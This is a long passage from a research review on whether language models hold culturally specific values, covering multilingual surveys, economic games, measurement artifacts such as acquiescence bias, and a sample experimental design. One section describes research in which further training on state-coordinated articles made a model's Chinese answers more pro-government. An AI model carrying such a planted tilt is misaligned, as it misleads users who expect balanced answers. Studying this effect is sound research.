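The size of the sample cannot correct for any bias in how Claude judged its own replies. Claude may count an ordinary courtesy in Hindi as warmth but miss its English equivalent. The adjustment for users' values has the same weakness, because Claude labelled those too. Hindi speakers could check for this bias by labelling a few hundred of the replies themselves. The researchers say they do not know what causes the differences between languages. They suggest that Claude's character training may work less well in languages with less data, that some languages' data may contain more professional writing, and that Claude may be following each language's conversational manners. They also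 leave open whether the variation is desirable.

### Towards the speakers?

None of this shows that prompting a model in a language moves its answers towards those of the people who speak it. Showing that requires comparing the model with the same human answers while changing only the language of the prompt. Farid and colleagues did this with dilemmas that Chinese annotators had judged. The models agreed with the annotators most when prompted in Russian, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind, whereas agreement should have been highest in Chinese if that language brought out Chinese values.

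The experiment by Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On their Chinese dilemmas, half of the human verdicts were against the writer, compared with an average of only 30 per cent of the models' verdicts. Most of the models were even more lenient in Chinese, which took them further from the human rate.

The broadest test is by Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*. They gave GPT-4o mini thirteen questions about whether acts such as tax evasion, divorce or the death penalty are ever justifiable, on a scale from 1 to 10. Instead of translating the questions, they took the wording from the questionnaires that interviewers had used in each country for the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They asked each question ten times in each language and averaged the answers. For a country with several languages,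 they weighted the averages by the share of interviews in each:

Nigeria = 0.546 × English + 0.285 × Hausa + 0.137 × Yoruba + 0.032 × Igbo

They then measured how much each pair of countries differed, first in people's answers and then in the model's. If the model adopted the outlook of each language's speakers, the two sets of differences would match.

The model's answers varied considerably between languages, but the variation did not reproduce the differences between nations. WEIRD countries and the rest of the world were closer together in the model's answers than in people's, while distances within each group stayed the same or grew slightly. The model's answers matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

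The pattern depended on the topic:

- **Cheating the public**, such as dodging fares or taking bribes: the model condemned it in nearly every language, more strongly than people do.
- **Private life**, such as divorce, abortion and homosexuality: the answers clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries. Since people there are more accepting, the model should be more permissive than people elsewhere, although one passage of the paper describes the gap the other way round.
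- **Suicide, prostitution and the death penalty**: the model was more accepting than people outside the WEIRD countries, with no consistent direction within them.
- **Political violence**: people reject it almost everywhere, but the model's answers ranged from rejection to the middle of the scale.

The last result may arise because "political violence" doesn't have a consistent equivalent across languages. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the answers depend on what the model takes the phrase to include, which could be an assassination in one language and a rowdy demonstration in another.

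Some of the convergence follows from the method. Interviewers in Kenya used English for 86 per cent of their questionnaires, so the model's answers for Kenya are mostly the same English answers used for Britain. The convergence is real for a Kenyan who types in English, but it shows little about how the model would answer her in Swahili. This problem does not affect countries such as Indonesia or Iran, whose survey languages were not used for any WEIRD country. A more serious limit is that GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024.

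Wedgwood and colleagues tested newer models and found that changing only the language hardly brought the models' answers closer to local opinion, which gives little reason to expect a different result from them. In the multilingual trolley problems, the languages likewise formed groups that looked little like the clusters of countries in the human data. The main exception is the shift towards China that Luther and Brown measured.

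### What the training text contributes

A model could learn different values from different languages only if it drew on different text for each. Farid and colleagues looked for evidence of this in OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, by searching that data for phrases from the model's answers. Most of the matching web pages were in the language of the answer, including 89 per cent for Chinese and 85 per cent for Spanish. But for Arabic and Hindi, the ten pages that matched most often were mostly in English. A shared phrase does not prove that a page influenced a verdict, and in English only about 3 per cent of the model's words matched the training data verbatim.

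Stronger evidence comes from politics. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced how text that the Chinese state scripts or coordinates gets from the web into models' answers. They found that 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training text, overlapped with such material. That was 1.64 per cent of its Chinese documents, but the share was 24 per cent among those that mention political leaders or institutions. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from state media 3 to 10 per cent of the time, so their training data probably included some of this material.

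The researchers then trained Llama 2 13B further on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese prompts were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time. The effect spread to other languages, especially those with similar writing systems. This is the only experiment in this section that changed the training text and measured how the answers changed, so it is the best evidence that text in a language can cause a difference between languages.

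Waight and colleagues asked commercial models about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine annotators, who did not know which language each answer came from, rated the Chinese answer as more favourable in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the models included GPT-4o and Claude Opus, so the pattern is not limited to models made in China. Across 37 countries, the less free the press was, the more answers in the national language favoured the government compared with answers in English.

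Developers do not publish their training data, and a company could also have treated Chinese differently in post-training. In an article for Good Authority, the researchers accept that none of their studies could prove the claim alone. The studies are still persuasive together, because the extra training gave one model the same tilt that the audits found in others.

This evidence concerns opinions about governments rather than fairness or family duty, but it suggests that the text in a language may not reflect its speakers' values. People in a country with a controlled press may disagree with much of what is published in their language. A model that learned faithfully from that text would move towards the views of whoever decided what could be printed.

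## Do these tests measure values in a model at all?

A researcher who gives a model a survey or a bargaining game usually gets a score, whether or not the score reflects a stable value. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number but a reading of zero would not mean the robot had died.

The comparison is less damaging if a value is only a regular pattern in what a model says and does, not a feeling. Even then, the score has to stay about the same when someone repeats the test, and it has to help predict how the model behaves elsewhere.

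### Changing the format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind cultural surveys of models: that a model's leaning survives trivial changes to the test, that its leaning on some issues predicts its leaning on others, and that a prompt can make it answer like people from a named country. They ran the tests on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version), Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large (November 2024 version).

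To test the first assumption, they took 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was the standard deviation of the countries' answers.

They also had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the five models which they preferred. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation (effect size 0.77) and almost none on attitudes to hierarchy (0.015). Preferences also changed when the prompt called the model a career coach instead of a hiring manager. Not all of these prompt changes are trivial, since a person asked for reasons may also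 judge differently. The effect of reversing the answer options is stronger evidence, because nobody's view of religion should depend on which option comes first.

To test the second assumption, Khan and colleagues had the models answer Hofstede's survey as people from 65 countries, then grouped the countries by their scores. Groupings based on one or two of the survey's six dimensions matched the grouping based on all six little better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so the result is a reason to distrust short surveys of people as well as models.

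The third assumption failed by a wide margin. Even with an optimised prompt, the models' answers were on average 1.94 times as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from one another. With a simpler prompt, the ratio was 6.14. Part of this gap probably comes from comparing single answers with national averages, which was also a problem in Pourdavood's study of Claude.

Khan and colleagues then showed how much a single design choice can matter. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality, using questions that forced it to choose. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking of countries when they used a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The forced choice may reveal a preference that training normally hides, or it may create one where none existed. The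 experiment cannot show which, but a headline about the value of Pakistani and American lives should at least mention that the questions offered no neutral option.

### Noise and signal

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) measured this kind of instability question by question. They gave twelve models the ten questions behind the cultural map, repeating the same prompt ten times and also trying thirty versions of it. For each model and question, they calculated

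noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across prompts) / spread between models

where each spread is a standard deviation. A ratio above 1 means that one run of the question cannot reliably distinguish the model from the average of the group.

Suppose a model rates divorce on a scale from 1 to 10. Its answers have a standard deviation of 0.3 across repeats and 0.9 across prompts, and the twelve models' average answers have a standard deviation of 1.0. The ratio is (0.3 + 0.9) / 1.0 = 1.2, so the question fails. Adding the two kinds of noise is cautious. If they are independent, they combine to √(0.3² + 0.9²) ≈ 0.95, and the question just passes.

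The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 model-question pairs, and exceeded 2 for 14 of them. GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions and GPT-4o mini on two. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.4 units on the map, but Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. A shift of 2.4 units could easily change which country is nearest to a model.

However, the "signal" in this ratio is the spread between models, not between cultures. If the twelve models agree with one another, the signal is small and each model looks noisy, even if they are all far from Jordan. In the invented example, if countries' average answers on divorce had a standard deviation of 2.0, dividing by that instead of 1.0 would give a ratio of 0.6. The question could then be used to place the model among countries, even though it could not be used to distinguish the model from other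 models. The ratio also depends on which models are in the group, since adding one model with unusual answers would make the rest look more reliable.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer about homosexuality differed from its answer to the first prompt in 25 of 29 alternative prompts. But the standard deviation across prompts was 1.23 points, while the most and least accepting countries in Pourdavood's data were almost eight points apart. The tests can therefore support only a broad claim about where models fall on the map. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on it under neutral instructions were in the self-expression half, and the other two refused too many questions to be placed.

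### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

A low noise-to-signal ratio does not make a test valid, since a model that answered 5 to every question would have no noise. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found that a milder tendency to give similar answers regardless of the question accounts for most of the differences between models on human psychological tests. They gave 56 models 29 scales and tasks measuring personality and willingness to take risks. They tested the ten commercial models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, in April and May 2026.

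Many psychological scales include statements that point in opposite directions. Someone who agrees with "I worry about things" should disagree with "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5, Meyer and colleagues separate the trait from a general tendency to choose high or low numbers:

trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

where F is the average answer to statements that express the trait and R is the average answer to statements that express its opposite. An invented example:

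| | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Model | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The person is fairly anxious, while the model tends to agree with any statement. A questionnaire with only the first kind of statement would give both of them a 4. One with only the second kind, scored in reverse, would still give the person a 4 but the model a 2. The model's apparent anxiety therefore depends on which kind of statement the questionnaire uses.

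Among nearly 21,000 people, those who agreed more with one kind of statement agreed less with the other, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82 across five personality traits. Models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with the other, with correlations from +0.61 to +0.81. Meyer and colleagues estimate that bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent between people. Five of the models answered every statement with the same number.

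This also defeats a standard check on questionnaires, which is whether answers to different items correlate. The models looked highly consistent on scales where all or nearly all the statements pointed the same way, but their consistency fell to about zero on balanced scales. Games have the same weakness. A model that always picks option B seems to favor risk if B is always the riskier lottery. Similarly, some models in Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma looked cooperative only when the actions came in one order.

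The 81 to 90 per cent is a share of the differences between models, so it could be high even with modest bias if developers had trained all their models towards similar personalities. The commercial models' bias was close to the typical person's on two of the five traits and about double that on two others. Meyer and colleagues also did not test values questionnaires. A preference for high numbers cannot explain why Claude Sonnet 4, in Pourdavood's study, gave homosexuality a 10 and the death penalty a 1.

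Still, the results are a clear failure of measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues define it formally, and in words it requires that

chance of an answer, given the trait and the group = chance of an answer, given the trait alone

If a person and a model are equally anxious but only the model tends to agree with everything, their expected answers differ, so their scores are not comparable. Sühr and colleagues give two reasons to expect such failures. Psychologists calibrate a questionnaire on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, which does not include models. The trait itself may also depend on having a body and a social life. Meyer and colleagues give the example of the statement "I like to go to parties".

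*MindShift* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the MMPI, a well-known personality inventory. When prompts gave large models a strong psychological leaning, their scores moved in the expected direction at least 95 per cent of the time. The inventory's built-in checks also flagged Falcon-7B, which had agreed with 96 per cent of the statements. These results are good evidence that the MMPI can detect a personality described in a prompt, but weaker evidence that it measures anything in a model that hasn't been given one.

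Models may also recognise what a question is about and give the approved answer. According to *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), a program that compares sentence meanings matched 77 to 81 per cent of standard questionnaire items to the trait or value they target, but only 11 to 26 per cent of items from a newer test that uses replies to specific situations. Instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests, made their answers depend more on the value an item targeted. Rewriting the items to hide their purpose reduced this effect. The finding is suggestive, as it comes from only four pairs of models.

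### Do the answers predict conduct?

A questionnaire with these faults would still be useful if it predicted what a model does. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues tested this in *Stick to your Role!* (2024) with 21 older models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mixtral. They had the models play characters from Tolkien's novels and fill in the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which scores ten values such as benevolence, tradition and power. The models then chose, in character, how many coins from 0 to 10 to give a beggar.

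In the more stable models, characters who scored higher on benevolence gave somewhat more, and those who scored higher on power gave less. But the correlations stayed below 0.3, and the test measures role-play more than a model's default values. Mixtral's characters were not stable. After short conversations on unrelated topics, such as chess or poetry, the rankings of the characters on each value correlated at 0.42 between topics. After longer conversations, this fell to about 0.16. With no character to play, Mixtral ordered its ten values much more consistently, with a correlation of 0.84 between topics.

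Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, tested models without personas. They presented 5,144 situations to 35 configurations of open models, each a model with fixed settings. Each configuration rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, and wrote its own. In one case, GLM-4.7 rated a response about support and financial advice highest, but preferred another response in all eight comparisons. Its own answer was about legal options and safety.

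Ratings predicted choices to some extent. In the median of the 17 configurations with enough usable data, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The order of the ten values was also fairly similar in ratings and choices (median correlation 0.73), but less similar in ratings and free answers (0.43).

The values questionnaire did much worse. In the STONIC data, its median correlation with the free answers was only 0.04 across 14 configurations, as *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) points out. People mostly use chatbots by asking for free answers, so we can apparently learn almost nothing about ordinary use from the questionnaire.

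Some of the missing correlation may be due to scoring error. Another model judged which values each free answer expressed, and Chetvergov and colleagues found that their main scoring method and a simpler one gave the same leading value only 31 per cent of the time. The models were consistent on a test that doesn't require scoring values. All 17 configurations that met the study's requirements for this test usually chose their own earlier answer over a ready-made one, though they may have recognised their own style rather than their own values.

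Models that imitate survey respondents can fail in a similar way. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), 37 models answered workplace questionnaires using the profiles of real Lithuanian employees. The models reproduced the direction of many relationships in the human data, such as the link between engagement and performance. But statistical predictions based on the models' answers were less accurate for real people than guessing the average, while predictions based on other people's answers were more accurate than that guess.

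### People are inconsistent too

Human respondents would fail some of these tests. In the study by Huang and colleagues, people often changed their choice when they saw a dilemma again, and their questionnaire answers matched their choices only somewhat better than the models' did. People also tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) puts this effect at around 10 per cent, citing earlier survey research.

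These comparisons weaken the objection from conduct more than the objection from bias. In the samples Meyer and colleagues compared, the relationship between answers to a statement and answers to its reverse had one sign in people and the opposite sign in models, which is a larger problem than ordinary human inconsistency.

Strict invariance also often fails between human cultures. Didenko and colleagues describe a dispute over the World Values Survey's index of emancipative values, which covers values such as personal autonomy and equality. Sokolov found that only the part about personal choices, such as abortion, works the same way across countries. Christian Welzel, who created the index, and his colleagues argue that critics exaggerate the problem, while Meuleman and colleagues reply that ignoring it distorts the results. A critic who rejects every comparison between a model and Jordan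 on this ground should therefore also doubt many comparisons between Jordan and Sweden. This does not excuse comparisons with a model, because the problem may be worse there.

### What remains of a game without stakes?

Even a reliable score may not mean the same thing for a language model as for a person, because a model has no wage to lose, no neighbours and no reputation. The meaning of a score depends on these more in some tests than in others.

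| Test | What a person gives up | What the test can still show about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | The money given away | Which division it produces by default |
| Ultimatum game (responder) | The offer refused | Which offers it refuses, and whether it follows the payoffs |
| Public goods game | The tokens contributed | Whether its contributions follow those of others |
| Costly punishment | The cost of punishing, and perhaps safety from revenge | Whom it punishes |
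| Moral story | Nothing | How its judgement changes with the facts |

The dictator game loses the most meaning when a language model plays it, because the model has no real money at stake. A villager who gives away a third of a day's wage shows that fairness matters to her more than that money. When GPT-4o gives away half of an imaginary 100 dollars, it shows which division it treats as normal, but not what it would sacrifice for that division. The ultimatum game remains more informative, because a researcher can change the payoffs and see whether the model's refusals change in response, as Bin Tareaf did. In the punishment games, the model's choice of whom to punish is more informative than its willingness to pay for the punishment.

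In the study by Cross and colleagues, GPT-4o agents with personas punished a stingy player more often when a future partner would hear about it. The agents had no reputation outside the prompt, so this result shows that the model can follow the logic of reputation in a story, as a reader can follow a character's motives.

Moral stories lose the least as tests when given to a model, because the villagers who told Barrett and colleagues how bad a theft was also had nothing to gain or lose by their answers. Still, a model has only read about theft, whereas the villagers had lived among people who might steal from them.

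A model sacrifices nothing when it divides money, but its choices can affect other people. When an assistant negotiates a rent or divides a family's budget, it changes how much money those people have, and its choices are evidence of whose idea of a fair share it applies. An abstract game is useful evidence about such decisions only if the model behaves similarly in the game and in the real task.

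### Rankings and scores

Didenko and colleagues tested whether a model's values carry over from one role to another. Their GYROval benchmark, from September 2026, has 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible options. Half set a religious or traditional option against a secular one, and half set obedience against personal freedom. A model's score is how often it picks the secular or free option. They tested twenty models in English, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and eleven of the twenty in Russian as well.

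The models picked the secular or free option 57 per cent of the time when they acted as someone's agent and 80 per cent when they judged someone else's behaviour. So how a model judges other people's behaviour is a poor guide to how it will act for a user. Scores also differed by about 21 points between topics, lowest on science and highest on family.

Yet the models tended to keep their places relative to one another. Didenko and colleagues measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. Across the four roles, W was 0.74 for obedience and freedom and 0.51 for religion and secularity, compared with an average of 0.25 for random rankings. Between English and Russian, it was 0.95 and 0.90 respectively, compared with 0.50 for random rankings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, but some models in the middle of the rankings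 moved by 9 to 14 places.

This is the best reply to Khan and colleagues so far, but it has a weakness. The options always appeared in the same order, and the option that counted towards the score came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where the researchers' automatic check could identify it. A model that favours the second option would therefore score highly in every role and both languages. Didenko and colleagues say a pilot found no substantial effect of order, but they have no record of the pilot's size or which models it used. They also did not reword the scenarios, and rewording caused much of the trouble in Nguyen and Ahmad's study.

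Even a sound ranking of models cannot show which people a model resembles. Suppose a model scores 57 as an agent and 80 as a judge, while people in one country would score 57 in either role and people in another would score 80. The model would match the first country as an agent and the second as a judge, even if its rank among models never changed. Didenko and colleagues did not give the scenarios to human participants, so they do not make this comparison. The stable rankings support the claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more secular than GPT-5, but not the claim that it is as secular as Denmark.

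### Tests made for models

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and develop new ones. They would first find the ways in which models differ, then design and check a test for those differences, rather than ask how anxious or extraverted a model is. One advantage of testing models is that a researcher can repeat a question with the options reversed, and the model has no memory of the first attempt. Meyer and colleagues mention two early examples of this approach. One collects judgements of more than 100,000 words, and the other classifies free answers to many paraphrased statements.

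Researchers disagree on whether a model counts as one respondent or as a population of possible characters. New versions also appear so quickly that a test calibrated on this year's models may not suit next year's.

For the question of whose values a model holds, the main drawback of new tests made only for models is that there would be no human results to compare with. Such tests could show that one model defers to authority more than another, but not whether either is closer to Jordanians or to Finns. That comparison needs a task that both people and models can do, which is a reason to keep some human tests and claim less from the scores. "GPT-4o gave away half in 100 out of 100 dictator games" describes the model's behaviour under one prompt, and it is true whether or not the model has a trait called generosity. "GPT-4o is more generous than the Orma" assumes that the game measures the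 same trait in both, and no study has established that.

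## How should a cross-cultural experiment on a model be designed?

Suppose a team wants to know whether language models refuse low offers in the ultimatum game more often in Swahili or Spanish than in English, and whether any difference matches how speakers of those languages play. The design below is an illustration and has no results. The team tests six models, two from each of three developers, and takes most of its methods from published studies.

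### Choosing the claim and the people

In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) argues that researchers should decide what kind of claim to make before they design a test, because stronger claims need more evidence. The claim that a model accepts less in Swahili than in English describes only the model, so it needs a test with stable results. The claim that the model, in Swahili, bargains like Swahili speakers also needs data from those speakers and evidence that the game works the same way for them and for the model.

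The team wants to make the second claim, so it varies the prompt language and names no country. It also avoids personas, as Wang and colleagues recommend unless the research question requires them. Asking a model to answer as a Tanzanian farmer would test how well it imitates one, which needs a separate experiment.

The team cannot take its human data from published results, because the field researchers used other scripts and people speak Spanish in some twenty countries. It therefore recruits players in three towns, say Dodoma, Cusco and Leeds. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the model. It also proposes sampling only adults with at least an upper secondary education. That may suit a test of ability, but in a test of fairness it would exclude many of the people field experimenters set out to reach.

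Half the people in each town play for a day's wages and half for imaginary points. The group playing for points is the closer comparison for a model, and the difference between how the two groups play shows how much real stakes matter in that town.

The number of players depends on how small a difference the team wants to detect. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asked people about all eleven possible splits in an ultimatum game. The study needed 490 people per condition to have at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting the target effect after correcting for eleven tests. The team needs fewer players if it chooses one main outcome in advance, the acceptance threshold.

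### Translating the game

The experiment uses 21 short settings for the game. One is a plain laboratory script, and the others change incidental details such as who supplies the money. Native speakers write seven settings in each language, so that not every setting is translated from English.

Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, show how much work a careful translation takes. Human translators and AI systems independently translated a ten-item English questionnaire into Chinese, and a panel of four bilingual experts merged their versions. The panel struggled with the item "The system seemed emotionally intelligent", and back-translation confirmed that its wording was doubtful, so four more researchers revised it. Schmidmaier and colleagues then gave the questionnaire to 400 people, some in English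 and some in Chinese, and checked that the items related to one another in the same way in both languages.

The last step matters because people can misunderstand a text even when its back-translation is good. A single game has no set of items to compare, so the team interviews some players in each town about what they thought the rules meant, as the field researchers did.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, used existing prisoner's dilemma templates that contained a translation error. The Arabic and Chinese versions describe the payoffs as penalties but tell the player to maximise a reward. Han and colleagues kept the templates so that their results would be comparable with earlier work, and warn that the five language versions amount to five different prompts. A difference between English and Arabic in their data could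 therefore come from the error, which back-translation would probably have exposed.

### Building the prompts

Each prompt puts the model in the role of responder and combines one version of every feature in this table.

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Setting | 21 |
| Wording of the setting | 2 |
| Order of "accept" and "refuse" | 2 |
| Offer out of 100 points | 12 |
| Responder's payment for refusing | 2 (0 or 40 points) |
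| Language | 3 |

This makes 6,048 prompts. The team gives each prompt to each model four times, each time in a new conversation, and collects 24,192 answers per model.

**Comprehension.** *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) asked a model about the rules of the prisoner's dilemma, the history of play and the running totals to check that it understood the game before relying on its play. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports accuracy nearly always above 0.8 on similar questions about another game. A single ultimatum game needs questions only about the rules, such as what each player gets if the responder refuses an offer of 30 points. The team asks these in separate conversations to avoid coaching the model. If a model passes in English and fails in Swahili, the team reports the failure and does not treat its Swahili refusals as evidence of a bargaining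 norm.

The schedule of offers contains the nine that Bin Tareaf used, from 10 to 50 points, and adds 60, 75 and 90. The Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea often refused offers above half, and a schedule that stopped at 50 could not detect this. Each prompt contains only one offer, because Wang and colleagues found that putting 25 decisions in one prompt made the choices of two small models less consistent.

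Half the prompts should list "accept" first, because a model may favour an option for its position. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the option in one position up to 92 per cent of the time. Telling a model that the order is random does not remove this bias.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues gave two older models a political questionnaire in ten nearly identical wordings. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 statements. Using two wordings in each of the 21 settings will not reveal every such effect, but it will show whether wording affects the answers more than language does.

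**Altered payoffs.** The 40-point payment for refusing comes from Bin Tareaf's test of whether a model calculates or recalls its answer. Generosity towards the proposer could confuse the results of that test, so the team gives the proposer 60 points after a refusal. A responder who accepts 33 points then gets 7 fewer than by refusing, and the proposer gets only 7 more, so generosity is a less likely explanation for accepting. People in the three towns play this version too.

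Han and colleagues suggest multiplying every payoff by the same number as a further check. The game stays the same, so a player who cares only about the payoffs should not change its choices. All five of their models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, changed how often they cooperated, often in opposite directions. When no payoff was above 1, every model cooperated more as a "selfish" player than as a "cooperative" one. The team repeats some prompts with 1,000 points instead of 100. If that moves the threshold as much as switching to Swahili does, the effect of Swahili is not good evidence of a cultural norm.

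### Checking the game against ordinary use

The team also checks whether the threshold predicts what the model does for users. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports a small exploratory test of a similar link between preferences and conduct, in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

For the illustration, the team writes a message from a user whose cousin has sold their shared maize harvest and offered her 25 per cent, and who asks whether to take it. The team sends the message in all three languages and varies the share. It predicts that a model with a higher threshold in one language will also advise refusal more often in that language. If the threshold changes with the language but the advice doesn't, the game is a poor guide to how the model treats its users.

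The team publishes its predictions, prompts and analysis plan before the first run. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) found that researchers' choices in setting up simulated participants can produce very different estimates of even simple effects. With so many prompts, a team that chose its analysis after the runs could find almost any difference between languages.

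### Why 100 samples are not 100 participants

If a researcher asks 100 villagers about an offer of 30 points, each answer comes from a different person. If she puts one prompt to one model 100 times, every answer comes from the same model and the same wording, so the answers tend to agree. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + r(n − 1)

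where n is the number of answers in a group and r is the correlation between answers from the same group. If r is 0, the answers are independent and the design effect is 1. With n = 100 and r = 0.9, it is 1 + 0.9 × 99 = 90.1. Dividing 100 by 90.1 gives 1.1, so the 100 samples carry about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. They show precisely how the model responds to that prompt, but very little about how it would respond to another version of the game.

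Real correlations can be even higher. Didenko and colleagues gave each model about 225 scenarios, 30 or 50 times each, and the median correlation was 0.985. Each model gave between 6,338 and 11,200 usable answers, but these contained only as much information as 214 to 296 independent ones, so repeating the questions added almost nothing.

The team should therefore use the setting as its unit of analysis, counting each one as a single independent piece of evidence. For each model and setting, it combines the answers in each language, finds the threshold for each language, and subtracts the English threshold from the Swahili one. This reduces the 24,192 answers to 21 differences between Swahili and English. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) similarly counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit.

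Translations of the same text should also be grouped in the analysis. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) analysed a mathematics test that repeats each question in many languages. Treating the translations as separate questions gave a standard error (the uncertainty in the average score) of 0.86 percentage points, while grouping them gave 1.62.

Six models are too few to support a claim about language models in general, because the unit of analysis for such a claim would be the model. Lin advises treating comparisons of fewer than five models as descriptive, and warns that common statistical corrections can fail with fewer than about 20. The team therefore reports each model separately.

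*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes two ways to interpret a model's repeated answers, as coming from one representative person or as random draws from a whole population. The second interpretation requires the model's answers to vary as people's do, but most models' answers vary much less. Llama-3.1-8B came close to the human spread in the games Wang and colleagues ran, with 0.218 compared with 0.231 for people.

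Even when a model's answers are spread as widely as a village's, the spread can have a different cause. Suppose half the people in a village always refuse 20 points and the other half always accept. A model that refuses at random half the time has the same refusal rate, but its spread comes from randomness in each choice rather than from stable differences between people. If the researcher asks again, each villager will repeat the earlier answer, but the model may not.

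### Disputes over temperature, sampling and forced choice

The temperature setting controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. Some researchers, including Röttger and colleagues, set it to zero to make answers repeatable. Miller objects that this changes the behaviour under study. A model that accepts 30 points in 55 per cent of samples at its normal setting would accept every time at zero, and would look certain. Zero does not guarantee identical answers. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs at zero produced 80 different replies. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect of temperature on play. They recommend the developer's default, which they use because users get it too.

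Researchers also disagree about whether to spend a budget on repeating a prompt or varying it. Didenko and colleagues describe a comparison at equal cost in which swapping the order of the options gave slightly more accurate judgements than extra repeats. Defenders of repetition reply that a few samples can miss rare behaviour. For estimating an average, though, extra repeats soon add little. In Miller's example of a right-or-wrong test, taking four samples per question instead of one halves the variance of the score, while unlimited samples would cut it by only two thirds. The team therefore takes four samples and spends the rest of its budget on settings.

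Whether to force a choice is the hardest of these disputes to settle. Röttger and colleagues found that several models never picked an option on the political questionnaire unless the prompt forced them to, and argue that a forced answer is weak evidence of a model's opinion. But open answers are hard to score and to compare with people's. The objection is weaker for the ultimatum game, because its rules also require human responders to accept or refuse. The team still counts replies such as "I'm an AI and can't take part" separately from refused offers. Only four of the twelve published studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed reported how many invalid answers they received.

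### Grading the claim

Bin Tareaf's SILICA experiments on small open models include a scale for grading claims:

| Grade | What a claim needs | What earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | It holds in the standard experiment in at least one model | Every finding except one |
| Robust | It also keeps its direction in at least 80 per cent of the altered versions, in three model families, and does not reverse when the payoffs change | Agents settle on a shared name |
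| Transferable | It also matches the human result within a margin set in advance, and the transcripts fit the way people behave | Nothing |

The robust finding comes from a game in which 24 copies of a model meet in random pairs and try to choose the same name from a list of ten. Several models agreed from the start, always on the first name listed. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent the list in a different order, five of these models still settled on one name, but took 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50. Agreement therefore did not depend on a shared order, though a shared order made it faster. The finding did not receive the top grade because the agents still agreed much faster than a standard simulation of the process, so the mechanism did not match the human one.

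The finding passed with exactly three families, and two of them, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, come from the same developer. Bin Tareaf also did not include the grades in the plan he published before the experiments, so "robust" may slightly overstate the finding's strength.

On this scale, a finding of a lower threshold in Swahili would be exploratory if it appeared in one of the team's six models. It would be robust if it appeared in models from all three developers and persisted when the wording, order and payoffs changed. For the finding to be transferable, the models' thresholds would also have to match those of the players in Dodoma, and the models' explanations would have to fit what those players said in their interviews. Even then, Swahili speakers in Mombasa might play differently.

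## What do the findings imply for models meant to serve many societies?

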